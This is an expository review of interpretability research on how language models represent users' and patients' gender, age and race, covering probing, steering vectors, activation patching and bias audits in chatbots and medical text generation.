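*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known example, a prototype called TalkTuner. A panel next to the chat window shows the model's current guess at the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Users can click on a guess to overrule it, and the chatbot then answers again. TalkTuner ran on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. Much stronger models have since replaced it.

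### Conversations with invented users

To find a direction for each attribute, the team needed conversations labelled with the user's age or gender. No suitable public collection existed, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat generate both sides of each conversation. For example, a prompt gave the user's gender and asked for a conversation that "reflects this user's gender". This produced 4,000 conversations for age, in four groups (under 13, 13 to 17, 18 to 64, and over 64), and 2,400 for gender.

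The team used GPT-4 to check the 13,900 conversations across the four attributes. Its classification of the user's group matched the intended label in 88% of the age conversations and 93% of the gender ones. Most age mismatches were between neighbouring groups, such as children and adolescents. The team also used GPT-4 to look for hidden correlations, where the invented user showed an attribute the prompt hadn't asked for. It detected these in 0.0% of the age conversations and 0.5% of the gender ones.

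That check doesn't rule out stereotypes. A language model asked to make a conversation "reflect" a woman's gender will tend to pick topics it associates with women, and a topic isn't an attribute of the user. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, criticize these conversations for conveying demographic information mostly through stereotypes. Chen's team also didn't rewrite each conversation for the other gender, which would have cancelled the difference in topics, as symmetric augmentation did for the clinical trials.

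The dataset originally had a non-binary category, but the team dropped it because the generated conversations and the resulting classifiers confused non-binary gender identity with sexual orientation. TalkTuner has separate classifiers for male and female, so it can still rate a user as neither or as strongly both, but that isn't the same as representing a non-binary user.

### Reading probes and control probes

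A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states. At every layer, Chen's team trained logistic probes that each separate one group from the others within the same attribute. They made two kinds, which differ only in which token's hidden state they use.

For a reading probe, they added "I think the age of this user is" to the end of the conversation as the start of a chatbot message. They took the hidden state at the last word, where the model is about to name an age. For a control probe, they took the hidden state at the end of the user's last message, where the model is about to answer the user.

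When the team asked the chatbot directly for the user's gender, it refused in 88% of conversations. When it had to complete the "I think" sentence in words, it gave the right gender 86% of the time and the right age group 60% of the time. In one example the team examined, the correct gender appeared in the middle layers, where a probe can read it, but the last two layers replaced it with a non-committal answer.

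To steer, the team added a probe's weight vector v to the hidden state h at each of layers 20 to 29:

h' = h + 8v

They repeated this for every new token in the answer. To compare the two kinds of probe fairly, they moved the hidden states the same distance along each.

| | Age | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Reading probe, accuracy on unseen conversations | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Control probe, accuracy on unseen conversations | 0.96 | 0.91 |
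| Reading probe, steering success on 30 questions | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Control probe, steering success on 30 questions | 1.00 | 0.93 |

The control probes were slightly worse than the reading probes at identifying the user's attributes but better at changing the chatbot's answers. With 30 questions per attribute, they succeeded on three more questions for age and four more for gender, which could be chance. Across all four attributes, they succeeded on 117 of 120 questions and the reading probes on 105, which is unlikely to be chance. A more serious doubt is that the team seem to have chosen the layers and strength for the control probes, so the reading probes might have done better with their own settings.

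Both vectors here are classifier weights, so this isn't another comparison of classifier normals with mean differences. Chen and colleagues suggest that the control probes steer better because they were trained on examples in which the model was about to answer many different requests. In their plot of one layer's hidden states, moving along the reading vector for older adults pushed the states outside their usual range, while moving along the control vector did not. A simpler explanation may be that the control vector comes from the position where steering begins, whereas the reading vector comes from a sentence about demographics that isn't in the conversation.

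A test on real writing fits this. The team gave the model five Reddit comments from each of 3,044 people whose gender was known. The reading probe identified gender with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, compared with 0.70 for the control probe and 0.50 for guessing. The request in this test was unlike those in the invented conversations, which should affect the control probe more because it was trained on the hidden state just before the model answers a request.

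### What high accuracy proves

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on counts of words and letter sequences in the same conversations, without any language model. It scored 0.98 for age and 0.92 for gender, about as well as the probes, and it needed only the user's messages to do so. The probe's accuracy of 0.98 for age is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model keeps track of its user's age. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations written by LLaMa2Chat, accuracy fell to 0.88 for age and 0.76 for gender, so some of the clues were GPT-3.5's writing habits.

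Chen's team had argued that the probes weren't just picking up the raw text, because accuracy rose in deeper layers. Garg's result weakens that argument a lot. The model may still have an internal representation of its user, as Garg points out, but these accuracies can't establish whether it does. The steering results are better evidence that it does, because a direction with no influence on later layers couldn't change the answers. But they don't show that the model normally relies on that direction.

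Real conversations also contain fewer clues about their users than invented ones. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), probes on Gemma and Llama models beat simple baselines for predicting users' demographics only in some of the later layers. Kimi, a large Chinese model, scored 58.6 when predicting gender from the conversations, compared with 49.8 for always choosing the most common group. For age, it scored 50.5, below the same baseline's 52.8.

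### A test that sees only the target

For the steering test, the team wrote 30 questions per attribute whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The chatbot answered each question twice, steered towards opposite groups: older adults and adolescents, or women and men. GPT-4 then picked the answer more targeted to one of the two groups. It had no "neither" option, so guessing would succeed half the time.

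The responses in many pairs were easy to tell apart. For a first date, the chatbot suggested jeans and boots when steered towards men and a sundress when steered towards women. Sometimes the tone alone would have been enough to distinguish them. A list of healthy meals for an adolescent opened with "Hey there!" and had emoji, while the one for an older adult opened with "Good day!"

So the vectors clearly changed the target attribute, but the judge never compared a steered answer with an unsteered one. If steering towards women worked and steering towards men did nothing, the two answers would still differ and the pair would count as a success. The age test used only adolescents and older adults, so it gives no evidence about steering towards children or towards young or middle-aged adults.

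The larger gap is that the test didn't measure off-target change. A question about hair is supposed to get a different answer for a man, but the test had no questions whose answers should stay the same, such as one about the boiling point of water. GPT-4 also didn't have to check whether the answers were true.

In one question on socioeconomic status, a user in Los Angeles asked for the best way to get to Hawaii. Without steering, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. When the team set the user to low socioeconomic status, the chatbot said there were no direct flights. Recommending a cheaper connecting flight would have been a sensible adjustment to the user's income, but the claim that there were no direct flights was false. The judge's instructions didn't penalise false statements, and one that made the answer look more suitable for a poorer user could even help it pass.

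A participant in the team's user study had a similar experience. He had explicitly asked for a 10-day trip to the Maldives, but when he set his socioeconomic status to low, the steering overrode his request and the new plan lasted 8 days.

### Nineteen people with the dashboard

Nineteen people, 11 women and 8 men, used TalkTuner to plan a party outfit, a holiday and an exercise programme. Most were students or researchers. After six turns of conversation, TalkTuner's panel showed their age, gender and education correctly 78% of the time on average.

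Averaged over all turns, the panel identified gender correctly 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women, and its accuracy for women hardly improved as they wrote more. Of the six women with more than four turns, the panel misclassified three as men. One had asked for camping ideas, one had mentioned enjoying the outdoors, and one had written "I don't own any dresses".

Chen and colleagues warn that the sample may be too small for the difference to be statistically significant. The three cases do look like stereotypes, though these could come from the model or from the invented conversations used to train the probes. In at least one case, the probe's mistake matched how the chatbot was treating the user. The panel showed a man as female, and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses to him.

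Three participants also found that the chatbot gave longer or more detailed answers when they set the gender to male. A woman who got better answers that way said she was sad that the best setting didn't match her own profile. If the difference is real, it is an off-target change that the 30-question test couldn't detect, because an answer can be recognisably feminine and also worse. Three people's impressions are weak evidence, but the team published the steered answers, so it would be easy to compare their length and detail.

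### Correcting a wrong guess

Neplenbroek and colleagues used the same kind of steering to correct such mistakes. They simulated users who state their group at the start and then discuss things associated with another group, such as a man who talks about clothing design. To keep stereotypes out of the vectors, they trained the probes only on short introductions, such as a greeting in which the user says they are 16. They steered three models towards the group the user had stated, then gave them prompts like "Write a story in third person about me doing my favorite hobby". The table gives the percentage of answers that mentioned only the stated group, without and with steering.

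| User's stated group, and the group the topics suggest | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, topics associated with women | 46 → 81 | 63 → 66 | 32 → 83 |
| Woman, topics associated with men | 41 → 69 | 54 → 87 | 26 → 92 |
| Older adult, topics associated with children | 19 → 28 | 58 → 67 | 34 → 51 |

Gender usually moved a long way and age less. For teenagers, steering Llama even lowered the figure, by 7 to 8 percentage points.

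The scoring was based on keywords, so a broken answer that repeated the right group counted as correct. As the team raised the steering strength, Gemma's stories mentioned the user's gender more and more, until the text broke down and consisted only of the group's name. The team chose a strength for each model and printed examples of the breakdown, which would not have been visible from the scores alone. Their setting for Gemma was 200, compared with TalkTuner's 8, but Gemma's hidden states are also much larger.

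Steering failed when the user hadn't stated a group. The probes had a "no information" class, trained on introductions without demographics, and the team hoped that steering towards it would make the models neutral. Instead, the answers to indirect questions generally mentioned the stereotyped group more often. A vector that separates "Hello, I want to ask you some questions" from an introduction that states an age may do little to remove a guess the model has made based on someone's hobbies.

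Taking a direction out seems to work better than adding "no information". Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, built pairs of conversations on the same topics, one with hints about the user's race, gender or age and one without. They subtracted the hidden states of the neutral version from those of the hinted version and averaged the differences to get a direction. If v is that direction scaled to length one, removing it means

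h' = h − (h · v)v

which leaves h with no component along v. The models then recommended films. Hints that the user was a child had changed the recommendations in all five models tested, and larger internal differences generally went with larger changes. In the three models where the team tried removal, it could suppress a hint's effect at least as well as a prompt telling the model to ignore demographics, which sometimes increased stereotyping. Scores on general benchmarks mostly held up. Whether the model still responded normally to the user's other attributes depended on the model and the attribute.

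### Counting what else changed

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much steering changed both its target and things it wasn't meant to change. They trained one matrix, A, to compress a hidden state into 128 numbers, and another, B, to write those numbers into a second copy of the model that hadn't seen the conversation. They adjusted both matrices until the second copy answered multiple-choice questions about the user the same way as the first. To change the model's picture of a user from male to female, they subtracted the average compressed state for men from the average for women and used B to add the difference to the model.

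On Llama 3.1 8B, this method changed 78% of the answers about the targeted attribute, compared with 21% for an ordinary mean-difference vector and 13% for a random vector. But it also changed 37% of the answers about the 12 other attributes. Some of those changes may be reasonable, since less education can suggest a lower income. The figures are averages over 86 pairs of groups, few of which concern gender, and they cover the model's answers about its user, not the advice it gives.

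The same study casts doubt on vectors learned from explicit introductions. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on messages that opened with an explicit cue about the user, much as Neplenbroek's team had. On Llama, these probes scored 0.99 on other messages of that kind but only 0.43 on natural conversations, where they had to predict the model's own answers about the user. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70. Using introductions keeps stereotypes out of the training data, but the resulting vector may not match the representation a model forms from hints.

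Fichtel, Prange and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation*, steered explanations to suit 11 professional groups, including philosophers, biologists and game developers. Their ordinary vector was the mean difference between 500 forum answers from one group and the answers from all the others. Their alternative started from a list of the group's typical habits and knowledge, such as "You include code snippets". They subtracted the hidden state for each item's negation from the hidden state for the item, then added up the differences.

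They scored each explanation for specificity, meaning how well it fitted the group, and for factuality, the share of its claims that a knowledge source supported. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with the group named in the prompt each time:

| Method | Specificity | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.128 | 0.322 |
| Prompt and ordinary group vector | 0.694 | 0.126 |
| Prompt and attribute-based vector | 0.386 | 0.264 |

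The ordinary vector made the answers fit the group best but cut their factuality by more than half. When asked how DNA works, the model steered towards game developers wrote program code for a "DNA system" and never explained DNA. This is the topic problem again. Game developers' forum answers are full of code, so their average contains code too. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with vectors made from one person's past writing. Fichtel and colleagues chose each vector's strength by its specificity score, so steering less strongly with the ordinary vector might have preserved more of the factuality.

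Nine experts from three of the groups then rated explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. The attribute-based method, this time with the attributes also listed in the prompt, scored 4.17 for fitting the experts' group, against 3.12 for the plain prompt. But the experts found the plain prompt's explanations more plausible (4.56 against 3.87) and more helpful (4.03 against 3.64). With Llama 3.1 8B, listing the group's attributes in the prompt without steering gave the best balance of specificity and factuality.

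## Changing a patient's gender inside a medical text generator

Medical students often practise on vignettes, which are short descriptions of a patient's age, gender, history and symptoms. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, for vignettes of patients with multiple sclerosis, and 94% of the patients were women. The disease is more common in women, but they make up only about 75% of real patients. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, they turned these patients into men without changing the prompt. They needed only the model's internal numbers for the word "Male", whereas TalkTuner's vectors came from thousands of labelled conversations.

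### Copying one activation

An activation is any list of numbers, such as a hidden state, that a network computes on the way to its output. Activation patching means saving an activation from one run of the model and using it to replace the matching activation in another run, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024).

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the technique for non-experts, illustrates it with three runs. The source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", produces "Paris", and the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", produces "Rome". The third run uses the Colosseum prompt again, but with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", copying that activation was enough to change the answer. Researchers usually repeat this at many layers and tokens to find which activations have this effect.

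For Ahsan's team, the source was a short sentence containing "Male", and the target was a prompt such as the request for a multiple sclerosis vignette. They patched one token at one layer. Each layer has two main parts: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. The team found gender mainly in the MLPs of the middle layers, and used layer 18 of 32. They also multiplied the copied activation by a number, the scale s, before pasting it in. If m is the MLP's output, the hidden state h after that layer becomes

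h' = h − m_target + s · m_source

Patching looks a lot like steering, but the numbers it adds come from a single example, whereas the mean-difference vectors in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), an audit of high-stakes decisions, come from many. Averaging removes most of what is peculiar to one sentence, and subtracting one group's average from the other's removes what the two groups share. Patching does neither, so it adds this unrelated content too, and a larger scale amplifies it.

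Suppose an MLP's output had only three coordinates: gender (1 for male, −1 for female), medical setting, and sentence wording. In this invented example, the source is (1, 2, 0.5) and the target is (−1, 2, 0).

| Change to the hidden state | Gender | Medical setting | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch at scale 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Patch at scale 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean difference, added once | 2 | 0 | 0 |
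| Mean difference, added twice | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Patching at scale 1 preserves the medical setting because the source and target share it, but patching at scale 2 doubles everything in the source, so the medical setting changes too. By contrast, doubling a clean mean difference changes only gender.

### Men with multiple sclerosis

Patching "Male" had no effect at scale 1. At scale 2 and above, it changed the patient's gender in every case.

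Random sampling can't explain this result. OLMo generates words partly at random, but only about 6% of the patients would have been men without patching. If patching had no effect, the chance of getting even ten men in a row would be 0.06¹⁰, less than one in a trillion.

The standard version of this test copies the activation at its natural size (scale 1), which wasn't enough here. The experiment therefore shows that OLMo can use a strong "Male" signal at this point in the network, but not that this one activation normally determines the patient's gender. The model may also infer gender from "multiple sclerosis" at other tokens and layers, which a natural-sized patch would leave unchanged.

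The published version extends the finding to three open models. It still locates gender information in the MLP layers, but its abstract no longer specifies the middle layers, so anyone using another model should probably search for the best layer again.

Race was more spread out than gender and harder to change. Patching one place could alter it only to a degree.

### What else the activation carries

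Ahsan and colleagues also copied the activation for "prostate", and this too made patients male, even though the word names an organ rather than a gender. The activation evidently includes something that OLMo's later layers treat as male.

But it presumably also includes something about the prostate, which counting male patients wouldn't reveal. To find out, someone would have to check whether the men created with "prostate" had more urinary symptoms or cancer in their histories than the men created with "Male". The same worry applies less strongly to "Male", which may also add conditions and habits that the model associates with men.

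The team's tests on non-medical sentences are more reassuring. Patching changed the pronouns in those sentences, so the signal isn't limited to diseases or to the vignette format. This is good evidence that the activation carries gender in general, but not that it carries only gender.

In a later study, *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for representations of race in two of Google's Gemma models using a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of numbers, most of them zero, with each number intended to represent one recognisable concept. They trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether a hospital patient was Black or white. The number most useful for this prediction was high for "African American", but also for cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and altercations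 with the police.

They then raised this number while the models read summaries of hospital stays and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Raising a number for white patients instead changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race as a reason.

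Ahsan and Wallace's own findings undercut their description of this as changing only the patient's race. If the number also stands for gunshot wounds and arrests, raising it could suggest violence directly, whatever the patient's race. The comparison with white patients doesn't rule this out, because the number for white patients may have no such associations. Writing "African-American" into the same summaries would be a better comparison. Ahsan and Wallace did this for other tasks, such as deciding on pain medication, and found statistically significant but mostly modest differences, one of which favoured Black patients.

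### Fluency is not enough

To check for damage, Ahsan and colleagues measured the perplexity of the text. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

where p is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely words each time. Garbled text has a high perplexity because hardly any of its words are predictable.

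Patching barely changed the perplexity. For comparison, a distorted reference text scored 15.54. So patching didn't break the model's writing, although steering too hard did break Gemma's in Neplenbroek's tests.

However, like the plausibility test on trial abstracts, perplexity doesn't show whether the patient is otherwise the same. A single changed fact has almost no effect on it. Suppose a 150-token vignette has a perplexity of 5, and the patient's age changes from one to which the model assigns a probability of 5% to one to which it assigns 3%. If nothing else changes, the perplexity rises to 5.02.

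The paper's own example contains a change of this kind. The patient becomes a man, as intended, but also goes from 42 years old to 45. One pair of vignettes isn't enough to determine whether patching caused the change in age. If the ages in OLMo's unpatched vignettes have a standard deviation of 8 years, which is a guess, two randomly chosen patients would differ by at least three years about four times in five, so sampling alone could easily produce the change.

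Sampling couldn't explain a consistent shift, though. With 100 patched and 100 unpatched vignettes and the same spread of ages, the difference between the average ages would have a standard error of 1.1 years, so an average shift of three years would be hard to attribute to chance. The same comparison would work for symptoms and medical histories, by counting how many patients in each set smoke or have high blood pressure.

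Even a real shift in age might not come from the "Male" activation's extra content. OLMo may describe men with multiple sclerosis as older than women with it, and stating the gender in the prompt would show whether it does. Patching in "Female" at the same scale would be an unusually good control for multiple sclerosis, because 94% of the patients are already women. Gender should hardly change, so any other change would probably be a side effect of patching.

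### From the description to the prediction

Ahsan and colleagues also tested whether the patched gender affects medical judgements. The model's predicted risk of depression was 3.5 points (± 2.2) higher for women than for men when they set gender by patching, and 3.6 points higher when they stated it in the prompt.

Comparing the patch with the written word is the best check in the paper, and a much better test than perplexity, because the written word is what the patch is supposed to imitate. If the activation had carried a lot of unrelated content, we would have little reason to expect it to have the same effect as the word. The match may be partly luck, given the size of the ± 2.2, and an average can hide disagreements about individual patients.

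Depression is more common in women, and a doctor might reasonably take that into account when little else is known about a patient. So the result doesn't show that the model is wrong about women. Doing the same would be harder to defend if the notes already showed whether the patient had depression.

In one clinical case, patching the patient's gender also shifted the ranking of possible diagnoses across 500 sampled answers. With that many samples, a clear shift is unlikely to be random. But a single case is weak evidence of how often a patient's gender changes a diagnosis.

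In February 2026, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues tested many more cases in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*. They wrote 50 vignettes in which the patient's sex shouldn't affect the initial diagnosis, gave male and female versions to four commercial chatbots, and asked for the five most likely diagnoses. At a medium level of randomness, the male and female lists contained different diagnoses for 58% to 78% of the vignettes.

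Random sampling clearly accounts for part of the difference between the male and female lists. Each list combined ten answers, which removes only some of the randomness. When the researchers increased the randomness, the overlap between ChatGPT's male and female lists fell from 0.76 to 0.50. The study does not report how often two lists for the same sex would differ.

Their other experiment is more convincing. They removed the patient's sex from each vignette and made the chatbots guess it. All four labelled every psychiatry vignette female and every cardiology vignette male, much as OLMo made nearly all its multiple sclerosis patients women. ChatGPT always abstained when given the option.

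### Changes without a direction

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of swapping a patient's gender with the effect of paraphrasing one sentence, a comparison that many of these studies lack. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, changed its answer in 14.9% of 919 exam-style vignettes after the gender swap and in 14.1% after a paraphrase that left the gender unchanged.

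So most of the apparent effect of gender may come from changing any words at all. They also reanalysed the *MedPerturb* vignettes, using two Llama models to judge whether a patient could stay at home, needed a clinic visit or needed further resources such as tests. Swapping or removing gender had no detectable effect beyond that of a paraphrase. With only 100 vignettes, they could have missed a small effect. A paraphrase can also slightly change a patient's story, which would make the comparison too strict.

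Counting changed answers also misses small, consistent effects. In a test on biographies, Yang's team asked a model whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing the person to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average, but very few answers changed because the shift was usually too small to reverse the model's choice. Random rewording raises some log-odds and lowers others, so its effects largely cancel in an average, while a bias shifts them in a consistent direction. The depression result has a direction, so it is more credible than a count of changed answers would be.

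The emergency triage audit *EQUITRIAGE* shows how different the two measures can be. Five models rated how urgently patients needed care, and the audit compared 9,346 pairs of descriptions that differed only in the patient's gender and first name. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its rating in 12.0% of pairs. Replacing the name with another of the same gender and race changed 9.9%, so the total hardly reflects gender, but the direction of the changes does. The model rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man, in about 765 pairs against 356, which is a net disadvantage for women in roughly 4% of pairs.

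Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super changed its rating far more often, in 43.8% of pairs, but the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out. By the same calculation, men were at a net disadvantage in under 2% of pairs. Counting changed ratings would therefore wrongly single out Nemotron-3-Super.

There are also large differences between patients that the averages don't show. When the gender was changed in chest-pain cases, DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent 91 times and the man only 10 times. In Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the ratio rose with age, from 0.91 for patients under 45 to 2.13 for those aged 65 and over. The effect of changing a patient's gender can thus depend on the patient's age, even when only the gender is changed.

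The gender assigned to a chatbot can also affect its answers. In *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare*, Liu, Ke and colleagues (2025) told models to answer as a male doctor, a female doctor or a doctor of unspecified gender. In over 90% of cases, the diagnosis was either correct in all three roles or wrong in all three. But when they asked whether the patient's gender was relevant to the diagnosis, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer in all three roles in only 59% of cases.

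Most of this newer work changes the prompt and looks at the answer. Few researchers have looked inside medical language models, and *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the area as underexplored. The results so far suggest that success on vignettes may not carry over to real notes. When Ahsan and Wallace set their number for Black patients to zero, the share of Black patients in generated cocaine-abuse vignettes fell from 88% to 46%. On patient notes and pain-treatment cases, setting several race-related numbers to zero changed the models' preference for "yes" or "no" by at most 2.9%. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex cases race may be more spread out and mixed with clinical concepts. Nobody has yet shown whether gender, which was easier than race to change in vignettes, is also easier to change in these cases.

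## Gender vectors without hand labels, and their use in bias audits

A language model can supply the labels for its own gender vector. In *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) gave eight open models sentences about people, asked what gender each sentence described, and sorted and weighted the sentences by the models' answers. (The final version is titled *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*.) In 2026 the same researchers used such vectors to look for gender and race bias in simulated decisions about loans, criminal convictions, university places and medical exam questions.

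### Letting the model sort the sentences

ChatGPT had written the sentences using gender-coded words, including adjectives for traits that people stereotypically expect of women or men. Cyberey and colleagues replaced words such as "she" with neutral ones in half of the sentences. Each prompt contained an instruction such as "Identify the gender described in the following", one of the sentences, and the start of an answer, "The gender described is".

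The disparity score of a text x is the gap between two probabilities for the next token:

s(x) = P(feminine word) − P(masculine word)

Each text's score is the total probability of tokens such as "female", "she" and "girl" minus the total for tokens such as "male", "he" and "boy". If the totals are 0.90 and 0.05, the score is 0.85. Texts scoring above 0.05 form the feminine group, those below −0.05 form the masculine group, and the rest count as neutral. The team sampled 800 texts for each gender.

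They took the hidden state h(x) at the last token of each prompt and averaged the neutral ones to get h̄₀. For the feminine group they then computed

a = Σ s(x)(h(x) − h̄₀) / Σ s(x)

and for the masculine group they computed b in the same way. The vector is

v = a/‖a‖ − b/‖b‖

This is the weighted mean difference. A text with a score of 0.9 counts three times as much as one with 0.3, so the vector mostly reflects the texts the model scores as most clearly gendered.

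Subtracting the neutral average h̄₀ affects the result only because the method scales each half to length one before taking their difference. Without scaling, h̄₀ would cancel because it appears in both a and b. Suppose a = (4, 3) and b = (−2, 1.5), where the first coordinate is gender and the second is something unrelated. Direct subtraction gives (6, 1.5), which includes some of the unrelated content. The scaled halves are (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6), and their difference, (1.6, 0), contains only gender. But scaling can also introduce unrelated content. If b were (−2, 3), direct subtraction would give (6, 0), while the scaled version would give (1.35, −0.23).

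The method needs no hand labels, but people still choose the sentences, the questions and the word lists. Stereotypes also affect how the sentences are grouped. A neutralised sentence such as "This person is nurturing" has no gender word, so a high score probably comes from a stereotype, but it still puts the sentence in the feminine group.

### The layer rule and the plain mean difference

Each layer gives a candidate vector. To choose one, Cyberey and colleagues projected the hidden states of new texts onto each candidate and checked whether the projection had the same sign as the disparity score. The error is

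RMSE = √[(1/N) Σ e(x) s(x)²]

where e(x) is 1 if the signs differ and 0 if they agree. Mistakes on strongly gendered texts therefore cost more. Among 100 texts, one mistake at a score of 0.9 gives an error of 0.09, and one at 0.1 gives only 0.01. The team chose the layer with the lowest error, leaving out the 5% of layers closest to the output. This saves testing the steering at every layer.

They then compared the method with the plain mean difference. In the table, r is the correlation between a text's projection on the vector and its disparity score. The other columns give the typical size of the disparity score (its root mean square) before and after they removed each text's component along the vector.

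| Model | r, plain / weighted | Score before | After, plain | After, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.81 / 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 / 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.89 / 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.69 / 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
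| Granite-3.1-8B | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

The weighted vector removed more in six models, the same in one and slightly less in one. The comparison favored this vector, because the test used the same kind of score that had set its weights. For six of the models, the two vectors also came from different layers, so the weighting may not account for the whole gain.

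Cyberey and colleagues call the remaining score "bias", but it also counts correct answers. A model that is given "she is ambitious" and outputs "female" is correct, and its score is near 1. A fall from 0.65 to 0.02 shows that the model no longer outputs a gender, whether the clue was a pronoun or a stereotype.

The vectors did work on other tasks. The team gave Qwen-1.8B sentences with a missing pronoun, such as one in which a surgeon reassures a patient. Removing the gender component made neutral pronouns the most probable on average. Adding the vector raised the probability of "she", and subtracting it raised the probability of "he".

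### Replacing the gender component

Adding the same vector to every text leaves the texts at different points, because they start at different points. Cyberey and colleagues first remove the gender component that a text already has, then add a chosen amount:

h' = (h − ρv̂) + λv, with ρ = (h − h̄₀) · v̂

Here v̂ is the gender direction scaled to length one, and ρ is the text's signed distance from the neutral average along that direction. The steering strength λ sets the new position. Suppose v̂ = (1, 0), v = (5, 0) and the neutral average is (2, 0). Text A starts at (6, 3), so its ρ is 4, and text B starts at (−1, 1), so its ρ is −3.

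| Step | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (6, 3) | (−1, 1) |
| Remove the component (λ = 0) | (2, 3) | (2, 1) |
| Replace it, λ = 0.6 | (5, 3) | (5, 1) |
| Add (3, 0) to each original instead | (9, 3) | (2, 1) |

Replacement gives both texts the same gender coordinate and leaves the other coordinate unchanged. Plain addition moves text A far past that gender value and text B only to neutral. Like replacement, GCAV computes a separate step for each text, but it applies no step if the text already meets the goal.

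For the audits, the team also scaled v so that λ would mean roughly the same in every model. They took the 90th percentile of the projections and of the disparity scores among texts with positive scores, and the 10th percentile of each among texts with negative scores. The length of v is the distance between the two projection percentiles divided by the distance between the two score percentiles. If the projection percentiles are −4 and 6 and the score percentiles are −1 and 1, the length is 10/2 = 5. Setting λ to 1 then corresponds to a text that the model would almost certainly classify as feminine.

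The method makes the replacement at one layer for every token, computing ρ separately for each. But the vector comes only from the last token of prompts that ask about gender. A token in the middle of a bank customer's profile may have a different neutral point, so removing its "gender" could also remove something else.

### An audit of four decisions

An ordinary bias audit changes the text and compares the model's answers. Auditors call this a black-box test, because it doesn't require access to the model's internals. A white-box test does. In their audit, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, compared the two on four simulated tasks:

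| Task | What the model reads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Courtroom | One remark by a defendant, in African American or white mainstream English | Rates of conviction and death sentences |
| Credit | A German bank customer's profile, with 20 facts such as savings, job and age | Probability of "Bad" credit risk |
| Admissions | Name, grades, clubs, recommendation letters and the university | Probability of "Yes" |
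| Medical | A patient description and an exam question with four options | Probability of the right option |

The study used three general models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B) and one specialised model each for law, finance and medicine. The researchers built race vectors with the same method as gender vectors. They showed the models sentences in the two kinds of English, asked for the speaker's likely race, and used the probabilities the models gave to words such as "Black" and "White".

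For the white-box test they set any explicit gender or race in the prompt to "unknown" or a neutral term, or removed it. They then steered with eleven strengths, from λ = −1 (masculine or white) to λ = 1 (feminine or Black) in steps of 0.2, and fitted a straight line to the outcomes y. The slope of that line is the sensitivity score. Since the strengths average zero, it simplifies to

slope = Σ λy / Σ λ² = Σ λy / 4.4

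It estimates how fast the outcome changes along the vector, as in Kim and colleagues' test for image classifiers. A positive slope means the outcome is higher for women or Black people.

The slope gives the change over one unit of λ, which is half the range, so a slope of −5 implies a gap of about 10 points between the two ends if the relationship is linear. The black-box score is the gap between two versions of a text. The two scores have no common unit, so a larger steering score doesn't by itself mean that the black-box test missed something.

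Some of the differences are still large. On the credit task, changing "male" to "female" lowered Llama's average probability of "Bad" by 0.7 points, while the steering slope was −5.1. On the courtroom task, the legal model Saul-7B convicted speakers of African American English more often than speakers of white mainstream English, by 2.9 points in the paper's table (about 2.5 in its text), while the steering slope was 19.7.

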